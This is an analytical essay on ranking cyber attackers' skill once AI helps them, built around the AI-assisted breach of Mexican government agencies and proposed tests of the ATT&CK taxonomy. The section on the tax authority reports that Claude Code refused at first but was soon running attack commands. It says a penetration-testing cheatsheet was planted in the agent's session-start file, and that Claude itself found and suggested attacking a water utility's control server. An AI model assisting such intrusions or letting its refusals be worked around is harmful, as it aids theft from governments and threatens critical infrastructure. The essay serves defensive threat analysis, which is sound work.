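### What defenders infer from an attacker's rank

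RAND, an American research organisation, sorts attackers who might steal an AI model into five levels, from amateurs to the most capable state agencies working on a top priority. The second level includes a single person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. STIX, a standard format for sharing threat reports, ranks attackers' sophistication on seven levels, from "none" to "strategic".

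Ranking attackers by skill helps defenders guess who carried out an attack and how many others could do the same, and decide how much protection is enough. For example, Google DeepMind argues in its safety policy that the people who would gain most from AI help with biological and similar weapons have low to medium resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal a model protected at RAND's third security level. That argument is weaker if an AI model can also supply the skill needed for the theft.

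Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that they describe attackers in widely varying detail. The start-up Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled actor" in its section on cyberattacks without defining the term. Five of the twelve describe no cyber attacker.

Zhang's own scheme is more precise, because it divides its six attributes into 29 tiers.

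| Attribute | Tiers | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 5 | Types prompts into existing tools | Redefines what people think models can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | 5 | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | 5 | One person or a tiny cluster | An institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure | 4 | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
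| Financial capacity | 5 | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | 5 | Under 24 hours | Six months or more |

In the first two rows, technical sophistication means skill with AI models, while skill at breaking into computers counts as prior domain knowledge. Zhang rates that knowledge "independent of what AI can provide", so expertise from a chatbot doesn't raise an attacker's rating.

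Many of the boundaries between tiers come from records of human attackers. Zhang based the financial tiers partly on forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The organisational tiers are based partly on a study of 254 terrorism cases. The time tiers draw on Mandiant's figures for how long intruders stay in a network, but Zhang added finer divisions below a week because AI may shorten attacks.

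### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Gambit Security recovered the attacker's working materials, including conversations with the AI, and published a full report on 10 April 2026. According to VPNCentral's summary, *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, one operator broke into nine government organisations between late December and mid-February, using Claude Code for the intrusion and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse what it found.

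Gambit says Claude Code generated and ran about 75% of the remote commands on the victims' machines. The logs contain 1,088 prompts from the operator, which led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. If those 5,317 commands are the 75%, roughly 1,800 others came from another source, such as ordinary scripts or the operator typing them directly.

The 75% is a share of commands, not decisions. The operator wrote about one prompt for every five commands, far more than someone who sets a goal and leaves would write. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*, based on conversations the attacker left exposed on a server, reports that the operator used the agent mainly as an assistant and interrupted it when it went off course. The breach therefore falls near the border between an AI-assisted attack and an autonomous one.

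SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) reports that in the attack on Mexico's federal tax authority, Claude resisted at first, but about 40 minutes after it refused, the attacker was running code on a live government server. At one point Claude edited a script eight times in seven minutes. The attacker had also saved a long penetration-testing cheatsheet in a file that Claude Code reads at the start of each session, so later sessions began with those instructions.

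Once the operator was inside, a 17,550-line program sent data from 305 of the tax authority's servers to GPT-4.1, which turned it into 2,597 reports on what each machine contained and how it might be useful. The operator gave these findings back to Claude. By the end, they had stolen about 195 million taxpayer records and could forge tax certificates with current government data.

Accounts differ on the number of victims and attackers. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts eleven government organisations and a water utility, while Gambit counts nine organisations in all. In March, Gambit described the attackers as a small group, probably fewer than five people. It later concluded that there was one operator, but other researchers have not settled on this, and Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*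 still called the attackers a group after the April report.

### How skilled was the operator?

If the operator were an expert, this would be a much weaker example of skill diffusion, because they could have done much of the work without AI. The evidence suggests that the operator's skill was somewhere between a novice's and an expert's.

The clearest sign that the attacker had limited knowledge comes from the water utility in Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, finds that the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. Without being asked to look for industrial equipment, Claude noticed a server that connected the office network to the equipment controlling water and drainage, recognised its importance and suggested how to get in. SOCRadar also says that elsewhere in the campaign, the attacker asked the AI to explain unfamiliar systems.

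Dragos adds that Claude wrote the entire main attack program, about 17,000 lines, from publicly documented techniques. A program of that size would once have suggested an experienced developer. The program is probably the one that sent data to GPT-4.1, although the two companies describe its functions differently.

But a complete beginner would probably have struggled to run this campaign. The operator began preparing in November and had prompts and approved commands ready before the first attack. Trend Micro describes an agent connected to Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and to a database of software flaws. Correcting the agent also requires some idea of what it should be doing. Thomson Reuters describes the attacker as having intermediate knowledge of cybersecurity and advanced skill with AI tools, which fits both kinds of evidence.

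So the case shows AI helping a moderately capable person do what normally takes several specialists. It provides much less evidence about what AI could do for somebody who has never broken into a computer.

### One attacker, two profiles

The next table places the operator in Zhang's scheme twice. The first placement uses what investigators have learned about the person. The second uses the tiers an analyst might infer from the results if AI had not helped with the break-in. These are rough judgements, especially about money.

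| Attribute | The operator's own tier | Tier suggested by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Advanced | Advanced |
| Prior domain knowledge | Educated (Uninformed about industrial systems) | Skilled |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed | Group or Specialised |
| Operational infrastructure | Dedicated | Dedicated |
| Financial capacity | Unknown, probably Low | Moderate |
| Time horizon | Sustained | Sustained |

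The first row stays the same because it measures skill with AI, which the operator had. Zhang's *Siloed* tier covers up to four people who share all the work, so the placement holds under either of Gambit's counts, provided the group had no more than four people. The difference in cost comes from the difference in staffing. In an invented example, five specialists paid $2,000 a week for ten weeks would cost $100,000, which is in the Moderate tier. Zhang puts even heavy use of a commercial model in the Low tier, between $1,000 and $50,000.

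An analyst with only the right-hand column would look for the wrong people. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) points out that a single operator using AI leaves fewer of the social and operational traces that analysts use to identify groups.

The analyst would also underestimate how many people could do it. Suppose there are 10,000 would-be attackers, of whom 5% have Skilled knowledge and 2% belong to a specialised group. If the two are unrelated, only ten people meet both requirements. With AI, an attacker might no longer need the group and might need only Educated knowledge, which 30% have, but would also need Advanced skill with models, which 10% have. On the same assumption, 300 people would qualify. The increase would be smaller if specialised groups mostly recruit skilled members, as they presumably do, but the number would still rise.

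The effect on how much protection a defender needs is more mixed. The Monterrey utility could no longer assume that only attackers with industrial expertise would find its control systems. But Claude tried many default and utility-specific passwords without getting in, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial equipment. SOCRadar credits better patching and tighter control of credentials with limiting the attacker's movement at the utility. Estimates of attackers' skill matter most when a defender decides to leave something unprotected because few people could exploit it.

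### Opposite rankings of the same activity

A later case suggests that security companies can struggle to rank AI-assisted attackers even with plenty of evidence. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, and the security company CloudSEK both investigated attacks that used the same server against Mexican organisations. Unit 42 says CloudSEK's report describes the same activity that Unit 42 was tracking.

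CloudSEK found an open directory on the server containing custom reconnaissance software, tested exploits and notes for each target, and judged the attacker to be a well-resourced and disciplined group. Unit 42 saw an intruder repeatedly fail to copy password data from a machine in April, then try numbered versions of a script until something worked. Unit 42 concluded that less skilled people were using AI to get past obstacles, and that their exposed server showed "a fundamental lack of operational maturity".

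CloudSEK mostly ranked the tools, while Unit 42 mostly ranked the people using them. The two rankings would have agreed more often before AI could write the tools. CloudSEK attributes the campaign with medium confidence to MexicanMafia, a hacking group that once offered 300,000 lines of an insurer's customer data for $400. That price is hard to reconcile with a well-resourced attacker.

This is only one disagreement, and security companies disagreed about attackers before AI. It is also uncertain whether Gambit's operator was involved. Unit 42 links its cases to Gambit's report, but CloudSEK says only that the attacker in the government breach followed a similar pattern, and notes that the breach was not attributed to MexicanMafia.

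Trend Micro had a related problem with a second campaign, against Brazilian financial companies. The attackers used many of the same tools and methods as the Mexican operator, and Trend Micro at first suspected a connection. It eventually treated them as separate because one left material in Spanish and the other in Portuguese, not because their techniques differed. The shared tools are widely available, so the similarity was never strong evidence of a single group.

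For now, an attacker's mistakes may reveal more about their skill than their tools do. Gambit and Trend Micro both learned about the Mexican operator from material left exposed online. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) says that all the AI-run operations it documented came to light through this kind of carelessness or through monitoring by AI companies, and none through the victims' own defences. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers, and may entirely miss experts who use AI and secure their servers.

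### Who gains more from AI, novices or experts?

Skill would still distinguish attackers if AI helped everyone but left experts well ahead. Guru and colleagues found only a weak link between sophistication and risk among banned accounts, but they studied people who had already misused AI and did not measure how much it had helped them. A controlled trial can measure that help directly.

Zhang describes one such trial in biology. In March 2026, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave one group of novices several leading language models and another group only ordinary internet search. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions. This is good evidence that models can supply knowledge to people who lack it, but answering a question is easier than carrying out an attack. AI might help novices more with hacking than with biology, because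 a failed command produces an error message within seconds and the model can try again.

Evidence from actual crime supports the same conclusion. Check Point Research describes EvilTokens, a phishing service whose customers don't need to know anything about AI. After stealing access to an email account, its software can read up to 5,000 messages, look for payments and write a fraudulent request in the victim's style. Unlike rented ransomware, the service adapts to each victim.

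Models can also do much of the work of finding and exploiting flaws. Check Point Research cites a researcher who used a standard Claude subscription to find a 13-year-old flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications. The researcher credited Claude with about 80% of the work. The other 20% included refining the result, and the work might have been useless without it, so the figure doesn't show that a novice could have done 80% as well.

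Cisco's threat research group, Talos, gives stronger evidence that expertise still matters. It found that attackers' skill largely determined how much they achieved with AI. Unsophisticated users could assemble malicious projects that technically worked, but they lacked the expertise to take them further. Check Point Research similarly found less skilled forum users debating which model to use, while more advanced attackers combined several models and gave each the tasks it did best.

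These findings are compatible, because experts can gain more from AI and still become harder to identify. Suppose there are ten novices for every expert, and that without AI a novice succeeds at some attack 5% of the time and an expert 50%. AI raises these rates to 40% and 90%. The expert gains 40 percentage points and the novice 35, so the gap between them widens. But if each person tries once, experts' share of successful attacks falls from 50% to 18%.

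How well success indicates skill depends on how many people try and on the ratio between the two success rates, which falls from 10 to 2.25 in this invented example. If novices still can't complete an attack, the ratio stays high and analysts can still treat success as a sign of expertise. Cisco Talos's evidence suggests that such attacks still exist. The Mexican breach suggests that someone with moderate skill may now be able to take over a poorly maintained government network.

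### Counting the model as one of the attacker's resources

Supporters of the existing rankings can reply that attackers should be ranked by capability, meaning what a person can do with the tools available, and that an AI model is one of those tools. On this view, the Mexican operator belonged in the higher tiers all along, and the old scale still works.

From a victim's point of view, this is mostly right. The tax authority faced the person and the models together, and an estimate based on the person alone would have been dangerously low.

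Including borrowed knowledge in an attacker's skill rating doesn't work for an AI developer, so Zhang leaves it out. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how much the model would add to what an attacker can already do. If the rating already includes the model's help, the developer has no baseline, and the model will seem to add nothing.

Capability tiers also go out of date quickly. Check Point Research reports a test on the Firefox browser in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Claude Mythos produced 181. An attacker who switched from Opus to Mythos could immediately move up several tiers without learning anything. A capability rating therefore needs to include the date and the model used.

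A more serious problem is that a widely available model can push many attackers into the same skill tier. The taxonomy would still cover them, since the label would be accurate for each one, but the label would no longer tell them apart. Analysts would have to rely more on Zhang's other attributes and on how carefully an attacker hides.

Recording both ratings would avoid much of this. It requires one more column, and the difference between the two ratings shows how far the attacker depends on the model. For an agent that no human directs, the personal skill column would be blank. Victims often won't be able to fill in both columns, since Gambit needed the operator's own conversations to separate the person's knowledge from Claude's.

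The difference matters most when someone can take the model away. Zhang borrows the Diamond Model's distinction between infrastructure that attackers own and infrastructure that belongs to an intermediary. A commercial model is in the second group, and the company that runs it can close the attacker's account. Anthropic reportedly did so in the Mexican case, which would have left the operator with only the skills in the first column until another model was available. Attackers are already preparing for this. Check Point Research found criminals stealing other people's access keys for AI services, and forum users recommending open models they could run on their own machines.

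## Tests that would decide between the positions

A claim that a taxonomy is complete can be tested only if someone specifies, before seeing the data, which version the claim covers, what the taxonomy is for, and which additions are allowed. If no version is specified, MITRE can add whatever was missing and the claim survives. If no purpose is specified, a taxonomy that fails to guide defenders can still be called complete because it labels attacks. If the allowed additions aren't specified, supporters of absorption can count any change as routine maintenance, even a new field for who chose each step.

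Medical researchers and economists publish pre-analysis plans, which commit them to a method and the outcome they will measure before a trial begins. Zhang recommends that AI developers likewise describe the attacker they have in mind before testing whether a model helps that attacker.

A testable claim about ATT&CK might be that version 20.1, with no additions, has a technique for at least 99% of the actions in intrusions run by AI agents.

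### Coverage

The coverage test needs a random sample of intrusions, some by people and some by agents. An incident-response company could take every tenth case from its files, whether or not the case looked easy to classify. Someone else would divide each case into events and remove anything that gives away the attacker, such as the name of an agentic framework. Two analysts would then separately assign each event a technique or mark it "does not fit" or "not enough information".

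Analysts need a common list of events because they disagree about what deserves a label. In one example from *CTI-HAL* (2025), a hand-labelled collection of threat reports, two people annotated the same report on a phishing campaign. One made 22 annotations and the other 19, but only 11 were in common, and the two agreed on eight of those.

The list should separate actions, such as logging in to a backup server, from decisions, such as choosing that server. ATT&CK has no entries for decisions, so a combined count would mostly depend on how many decisions someone chose to list. The analysts should also fill in an actor profile for each case and be able to mark any field "does not fit".

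If AI attackers are only variants of human attackers, agents' actions should fall outside the existing categories about as rarely as people's do. If the taxonomies need additions, agents should produce more cases that don't fit than people do, mainly among decisions. If agents need a new actor category, the sponsor and motive fields should fail when nobody directed the agent, though any result for actions would be consistent with this position.

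#### Measuring agreement with kappa

A misfit is weak evidence if only one of the two analysts sees it. Cohen's kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of events on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose two analysts judge 100 events:

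| | Analyst B: fits | Analyst B: does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A: fits | 90 | 4 |
| Analyst A: does not fit | 4 | 2 |

The two analysts agree on 92 of the 100 events. But each says "fits" 94% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.94² + 0.06², or 88.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. The test is about misfits, and the analysts rarely agree on those. At least one of them saw a misfit in ten events, but both did in only two.

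Kappa can be very high when the labels are simple. *AiCEF* (2022), which describes a tool for writing cybersecurity exercises, reports a kappa of 0.98 for two people who sorted the words of incident reports into attackers, attacks, victims and everything else. ATT&CK techniques are harder to label consistently. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), two annotators averaged 0.68 across 114 techniques, and only 57% of the techniques passed the project's quality threshold of 0.7. These figures come after the annotators reconsidered 981 sentences on which agreement had been low, so their agreement before that review would be a better guide to how well independent analysts agree.

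*CTI2TTP* (2026) reports agreement of 0.76, measured by kappa, before disagreements were resolved. It warns that kappa is less informative when some labels are rare, and adds a measure that weights rare and common techniques equally. For *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*, two researchers checked 147 existing ATT&CK labels, which is easier than choosing labels from scratch. Their agreement was 0.67 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

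Researchers running a coverage study could therefore expect a kappa of around 0.7 for the choice of technique. They would have to report agreement on "does not fit" separately, which could be much lower.

#### What zero misfits would show

Guru and colleagues, who mapped a year of banned Claude accounts to ATT&CK, found a category for all 13,873 of their observations. If the true share of misfits is q, the chance of seeing none in n independent random observations is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest misfit rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, makes that chance 5%:

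(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, q would be below about 0.02% with 13,873 observations, or roughly one misfit in 4,600, which would practically settle the question of coverage.

Anthropic's data do not support this bound. The observations came from 832 accounts, and those from the same account are not independent because one person's habits affect them all. If each account counts only once, the bound rises to 3/832, or 0.36%. The accounts weren't a random sample either, since Guru and colleagues chose those with enough detail to map.

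The most serious problem is that the method may have had no way to record a misfit. If d is the chance that the researchers would record a misfit when one occurred, the upper bound on the true rate becomes 3/(dn). That bound is 2.2% if they would have recorded one misfit in a hundred, and the data would give no upper limit if they would have recorded none.

A much smaller random sample would be more useful. If none of 300 agent-run intrusions contained an agreed misfit, the true rate would probably be below 1%. If 15 of 300 agent-run intrusions contained one, compared with three of 300 human-run intrusions, the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance.

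#### What could mislead the coverage test

AI agents often leave detailed records of their reasoning, which human attackers usually don't. The extra detail gives analysts more chances to find something odd in an agent's attack, so they should use only the victims' logs for both kinds of attacker.

A broad category can seem to cover behavior that its definition doesn't describe. MITRE lists LAMEHUG, a malicious program used by the hacking group APT28, under a sub-technique called Artificial Intelligence, which covers obtaining access to AI tools. LAMEHUG queries a language model for commands to run on a machine it has already infected. An analyst could say that the label fits because the attackers needed a model, or that it doesn't fit because it doesn't describe what the program does with the model. The plan should set a rule for such cases in advance, for example that a technique's definition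 must describe the action itself.

### Discrimination

The discrimination test checks whether knowing that an attack was autonomous improves predictions of damage or spread when analysts already know the techniques. Researchers would build one statistical model that predicts the outcome from the techniques and the type of victim, and a second that also uses whether an agent chose the steps. They would then compare how accurately the two models predict the outcomes of intrusions that weren't used to build either one.

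Suppose 200 intrusions begin with the same techniques, half carried out by people and half by agents, and the intruder reaches more than ten machines in 30% of them. The first model, which uses only the techniques, can do no better than predict 30% for every intrusion. If the true rates are 45% for agents and 15% for people, the second model can predict those rates because it also uses the type of attacker.

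The improvement lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19. This score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the attacker spread and 0 if not, so lower is better. If agents and people had both spread in 30% of cases, the score would have stayed at 0.21, and the autonomy label would not have improved the predictions.

A third model should include pace, such as the median time between steps. Supporters of absorption would expect autonomy not to improve the predictions once pace is included, because they think speed is one of the few things that has changed. People who want a category for orchestration would expect autonomy, or a measure of how much each step used earlier discoveries, to still improve them. Supporters of a new actor category would expect a further gain from including whether a human had directed the agent, especially in predicting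 which targets it would choose and whether it would return.

The outcome has to be measured from victims' reports of the number of machines reached, records stolen or money lost. Anthropic's risk score would not work as the outcome measure because it partly measures how much the AI contributed.

A complete list of techniques can also include much of the outcome the models are meant to predict, because moving to other machines is itself a form of spread. Researchers could avoid this by giving the models only the first five techniques in each intrusion.

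Another difficulty is that attackers choose when to use agents. If they use agents against thousands of poorly protected firms but attack banks by hand, agents may look more successful than they are, so researchers would have to compare attacks on similar victims. They would also need evidence of autonomy that does not depend on the damage, since an investigator may be quicker to call a fast, destructive attack autonomous. The best evidence of autonomy is in AI companies' logs and on servers that attackers leave exposed, while the outcomes are in victims' records, so somebody would have to link the two.

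Smaller differences take more cases to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 15% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 35 intrusions of each kind. For a difference between 35% and 25%, they would need about 330 of each kind.

### Guidance

A guidance test would have people and agents attack identical copies of a network. Defenders would set up the copies using ATT&CK's detections and mitigations. A team would then respond to alerts without knowing which kind of attacker it faced. The main result would be how often each kind reached a chosen target, such as the pump firm's drawings.

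The researchers would also run the agents at human pace by adding delays between their commands. In another version they would delete the agents' notes between sessions, which removes much of their reasoning continuity. The results might look like this:

| Attacker | Pace | Notes between sessions | Attacks that succeed (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Human | Kept | 40% |
| Agents | Full speed | Kept | 80% |
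| Agents | Human | Kept | 55% |
| Agents | Human | Deleted | 40% |

In this example, speed accounts for 25 points of the 40-percentage-point gap between agents and people, and the notes account for the other 15. Supporters of absorption would expect the slowed agents to do no better than people, even when the agents have their notes. If the slowed agents did better, supporters of additions would have good evidence that something besides speed matters. But the missing category might be continuity rather than AI, so the researchers should also test human teams with equally thorough notes.

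#### What a real trial shows

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) have already run part of this experiment in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. All the attackers used the same kind of virtual machine, and the professionals received accounts with student-level access. The agents included ARTEMIS, the researchers' own framework, which is not the ARTEX framework that criminals later adopted.

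The score rewarded findings that were severe or technically difficult. The table gives some of the results over ten hours.

| Attacker | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring person | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring person | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

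The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten people. It cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional, while the version with GPT-5 cost about $18. These models are now more than a year old, so the trial is more useful as an example of how to run a comparison than as evidence of what agents can do today.

It also shows that people and agents can differ while using the same techniques. Lin and colleagues labelled the attackers' methods with ATT&CK numbers and found that both groups scanned the network, picked a target, probed it and tried to exploit it. But one person noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it, while ARTEMIS immediately sent a sub-agent (a background helper) to investigate each promising result. The best people were more likely to use one weakness to get deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on.

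One old server had encryption so outdated that modern browsers would not open its login page. The people gave up, but ARTEMIS got in from the command line. A defender would not have learned from the ATT&CK technique that agents could get past this accidental protection.

The trial cannot settle the question of guidance because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have stopped. Ten people are also too few for firm statistical conclusions. Lin and colleagues plan to build copies of the environment that others can run, and to connect them to defensive tools. These copies would provide much of what a guidance test needs.

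#### Cost and complications

The professionals each received $2,000. Detecting a gap as large as 80% against 40% would take about 20 attacks of each kind, so paying the professionals would cost $40,000. Detecting 55% against 40% would take about 170 of each, and the professionals' pay alone would cost $340,000. Comparing fast and slow agents would be much cheaper, since about 50 attacks at each speed should be enough to detect 80% against 55%. Researchers could therefore measure the effect of speed fairly soon, but would need a large budget to find out whether slowed agents still have an advantage over people.

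Slowing an agent also takes more than adding a delay. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and eight slow sub-agents can still get more done than one person. The researchers would have to limit the total number of commands per hour across all sub-agents. The agent could still use the pauses to plan, but a person can do that too.

Detection rules that cover a technique may still protect less well against agents than against human attackers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes a case study of 144 detection rules in which the ATT&CK labels alone did not show how deep or good the coverage was. A rule for password theft might detect a tool popular with human attackers but miss a script an agent has just written, although both count as OS Credential Dumping. The researchers should therefore record which rules fired for each attacker. If agents succeed mainly by avoiding narrow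 rules, defenders need to improve the rules rather than add categories to the taxonomy.

A testing company could provide the network and the defenders. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined PIVOT, a programme run by the British company SE Labs, while MITRE's product evaluations face changes. Security companies want their products to do well, so the researchers should publish the plan and the measure of success before the attacks begin.

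The contest would not test the third position, because somebody would have told every agent to attack. Testing it requires a different exercise, in which two groups of responders receive the same evidence from an attack that nobody ordered. One group would use ordinary actor profiles. The other would also have a category for undirected agents, with instructions to find the agent's operator and ask the operator to switch it off. If the second group stopped the attack sooner, that would show the category is useful. The exercise should also include attacks by people, because a team that wrongly suspects an agent could waste hours looking for an operator who doesn't exist.

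### Revision

In the revision test, researchers would count the categories that MITRE added or redefined in each release because attackers use AI, and compare that number with the usual rate of change. MITRE publishes machine-readable lists of changes, so anyone could do this with little effort.

It is difficult to decide which additions were made "because of AI." At least six of the April 2026 additions in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* mention AI. One describes hiding text in invisible characters and mentions concealed instructions to AI systems only as an example. Another, Generate Content, includes material that people write by hand. Of the six, only Query Public AI Services could not exist without AI. The count is therefore at least six if any mention of AI qualifies, but one if the technique must depend on AI. None of the six describes an agent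 that chooses the steps of an attack.

Some additions are also old techniques under new numbers. Because MITRE split Defense Evasion in April, the changelog lists several existing techniques for disabling security tools as new. Other releases mostly change other material, such as MITRE's advice on detection in version 18. The researchers should count only new or altered definitions of attackers' behaviour. They should also separate attacks by AI from attacks on AI, so a prompt injection against a company's chatbot would not count.

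The usual rate of new entries should include those added for earlier changes in technology. MITRE added groups of techniques for cloud services in 2019 and for containers, a way of packaging software, in 2021. If AI leads to about as many new entries as those changes did, supporters of absorption can reasonably call the increase ordinary growth. People who want additions would expect more entries, including at least one category that runs across tactics. Supporters of the third position would expect MITRE to change how it records actors, perhaps by adding a type of entry for agents that nobody directed.

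How long a taxonomy takes to add an observed technique depends on how specific the entry has to be. MITRE created its broad sub-technique for obtaining AI tools 26 days after Microsoft's February 2024 report on attackers' use of language models, according to Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a copy of MITRE's entry. MITRE took about two years to add a more specific entry, Query Public AI Services, which cites the same report. A fair test would record both delays, because a defender may need only the broad entry.

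MITRE can add individual cases faster than that. Its entry for GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude Code, appeared about five months after Anthropic's report, and its entry for the breach of Mexican government agencies appeared about six months after Gambit Security's full report.

This test takes the least work of the four but is also the easiest to misread, because the count reflects what MITRE's editors consider worth adding, which may differ from what defenders need.

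### Which results should change people's minds

The table sets out what each position predicts and how far existing evidence answers the test.

| Test | AI attackers are variants | The categories need additions | Undirected agents are a new kind of attacker | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Misfits are equally rare for people and agents | Agents produce more misfits, mainly in decisions | Actor profiles fail when nobody directed the agent | **Partly answered:** most recorded actions have a label, but nobody has compared random samples |
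| Discrimination | Autonomy adds nothing once techniques and pace are known | Autonomy or continuity still improves predictions | Knowing that nobody directed the agent improves them further | **Open:** nobody has tested this against damage to victims |
| Guidance | Slowed agents do no better than people | Slowed agents still do better | Responders do better with a separate category | **Open:** the trial against professionals had no real defence |
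| Revision | Additions stay few and fit under existing tactics | MITRE adds a category that runs across tactics | MITRE changes how it records actors | **Partly answered:** additions are few so far, and none covers orchestration |

Supporters of absorption should accept the guidance test as decisive. They say that agents are faster and more numerous but otherwise attack in familiar ways, and the test controls for both differences by slowing the agents and using matched networks. If the slowed agents still succeeded clearly more often than people, and narrow detection rules did not explain it, supporters would have to accept that something about agents other than speed and scale matters to defenders. A perfect coverage score would not counter that result, because most of their opponents already agree that the actions have labels.

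People who want a category for orchestration argue that a list of techniques misses what makes some attackers dangerous. The better test of their position is whether the category helps distinguish more dangerous attackers from less dangerous ones. If analysts already knew an attacker's techniques and pace, and learning about its autonomy or continuity didn't improve their predictions of damage, supporters should give up the claim that the new category would identify dangerous attackers. They could still want it for record-keeping, but that is a much weaker reason to change a standard that thousands of organisations use.

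The third position depends on the exercise with two groups of responders. Supporters of this position concede that ATT&CK can label an undirected agent's actions, so they need to show that knowing nobody ordered an attack helps a defender end it. The discrimination test could also show this, but it would need dozens of attacks by undirected agents, and investigators have documented very few in detail. The exercise can start with the records of the Hugging Face break-in.
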